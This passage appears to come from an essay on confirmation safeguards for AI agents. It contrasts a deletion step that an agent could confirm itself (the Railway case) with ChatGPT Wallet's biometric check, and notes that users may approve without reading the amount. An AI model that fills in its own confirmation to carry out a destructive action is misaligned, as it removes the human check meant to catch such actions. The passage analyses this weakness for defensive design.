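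A confirmation step, which Crane found missing at Railway, helps only if the agent can't complete it. An agent that can write `volumeDelete` can also write an extra field confirming the deletion. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for a limited group of US subscribers on 13 November 2026, asks the user to check the products, amount and card, then confirm with a method such as a face scan or fingerprint, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. The agent can't provide the fingerprint, but the user may provide it without reading the amount.
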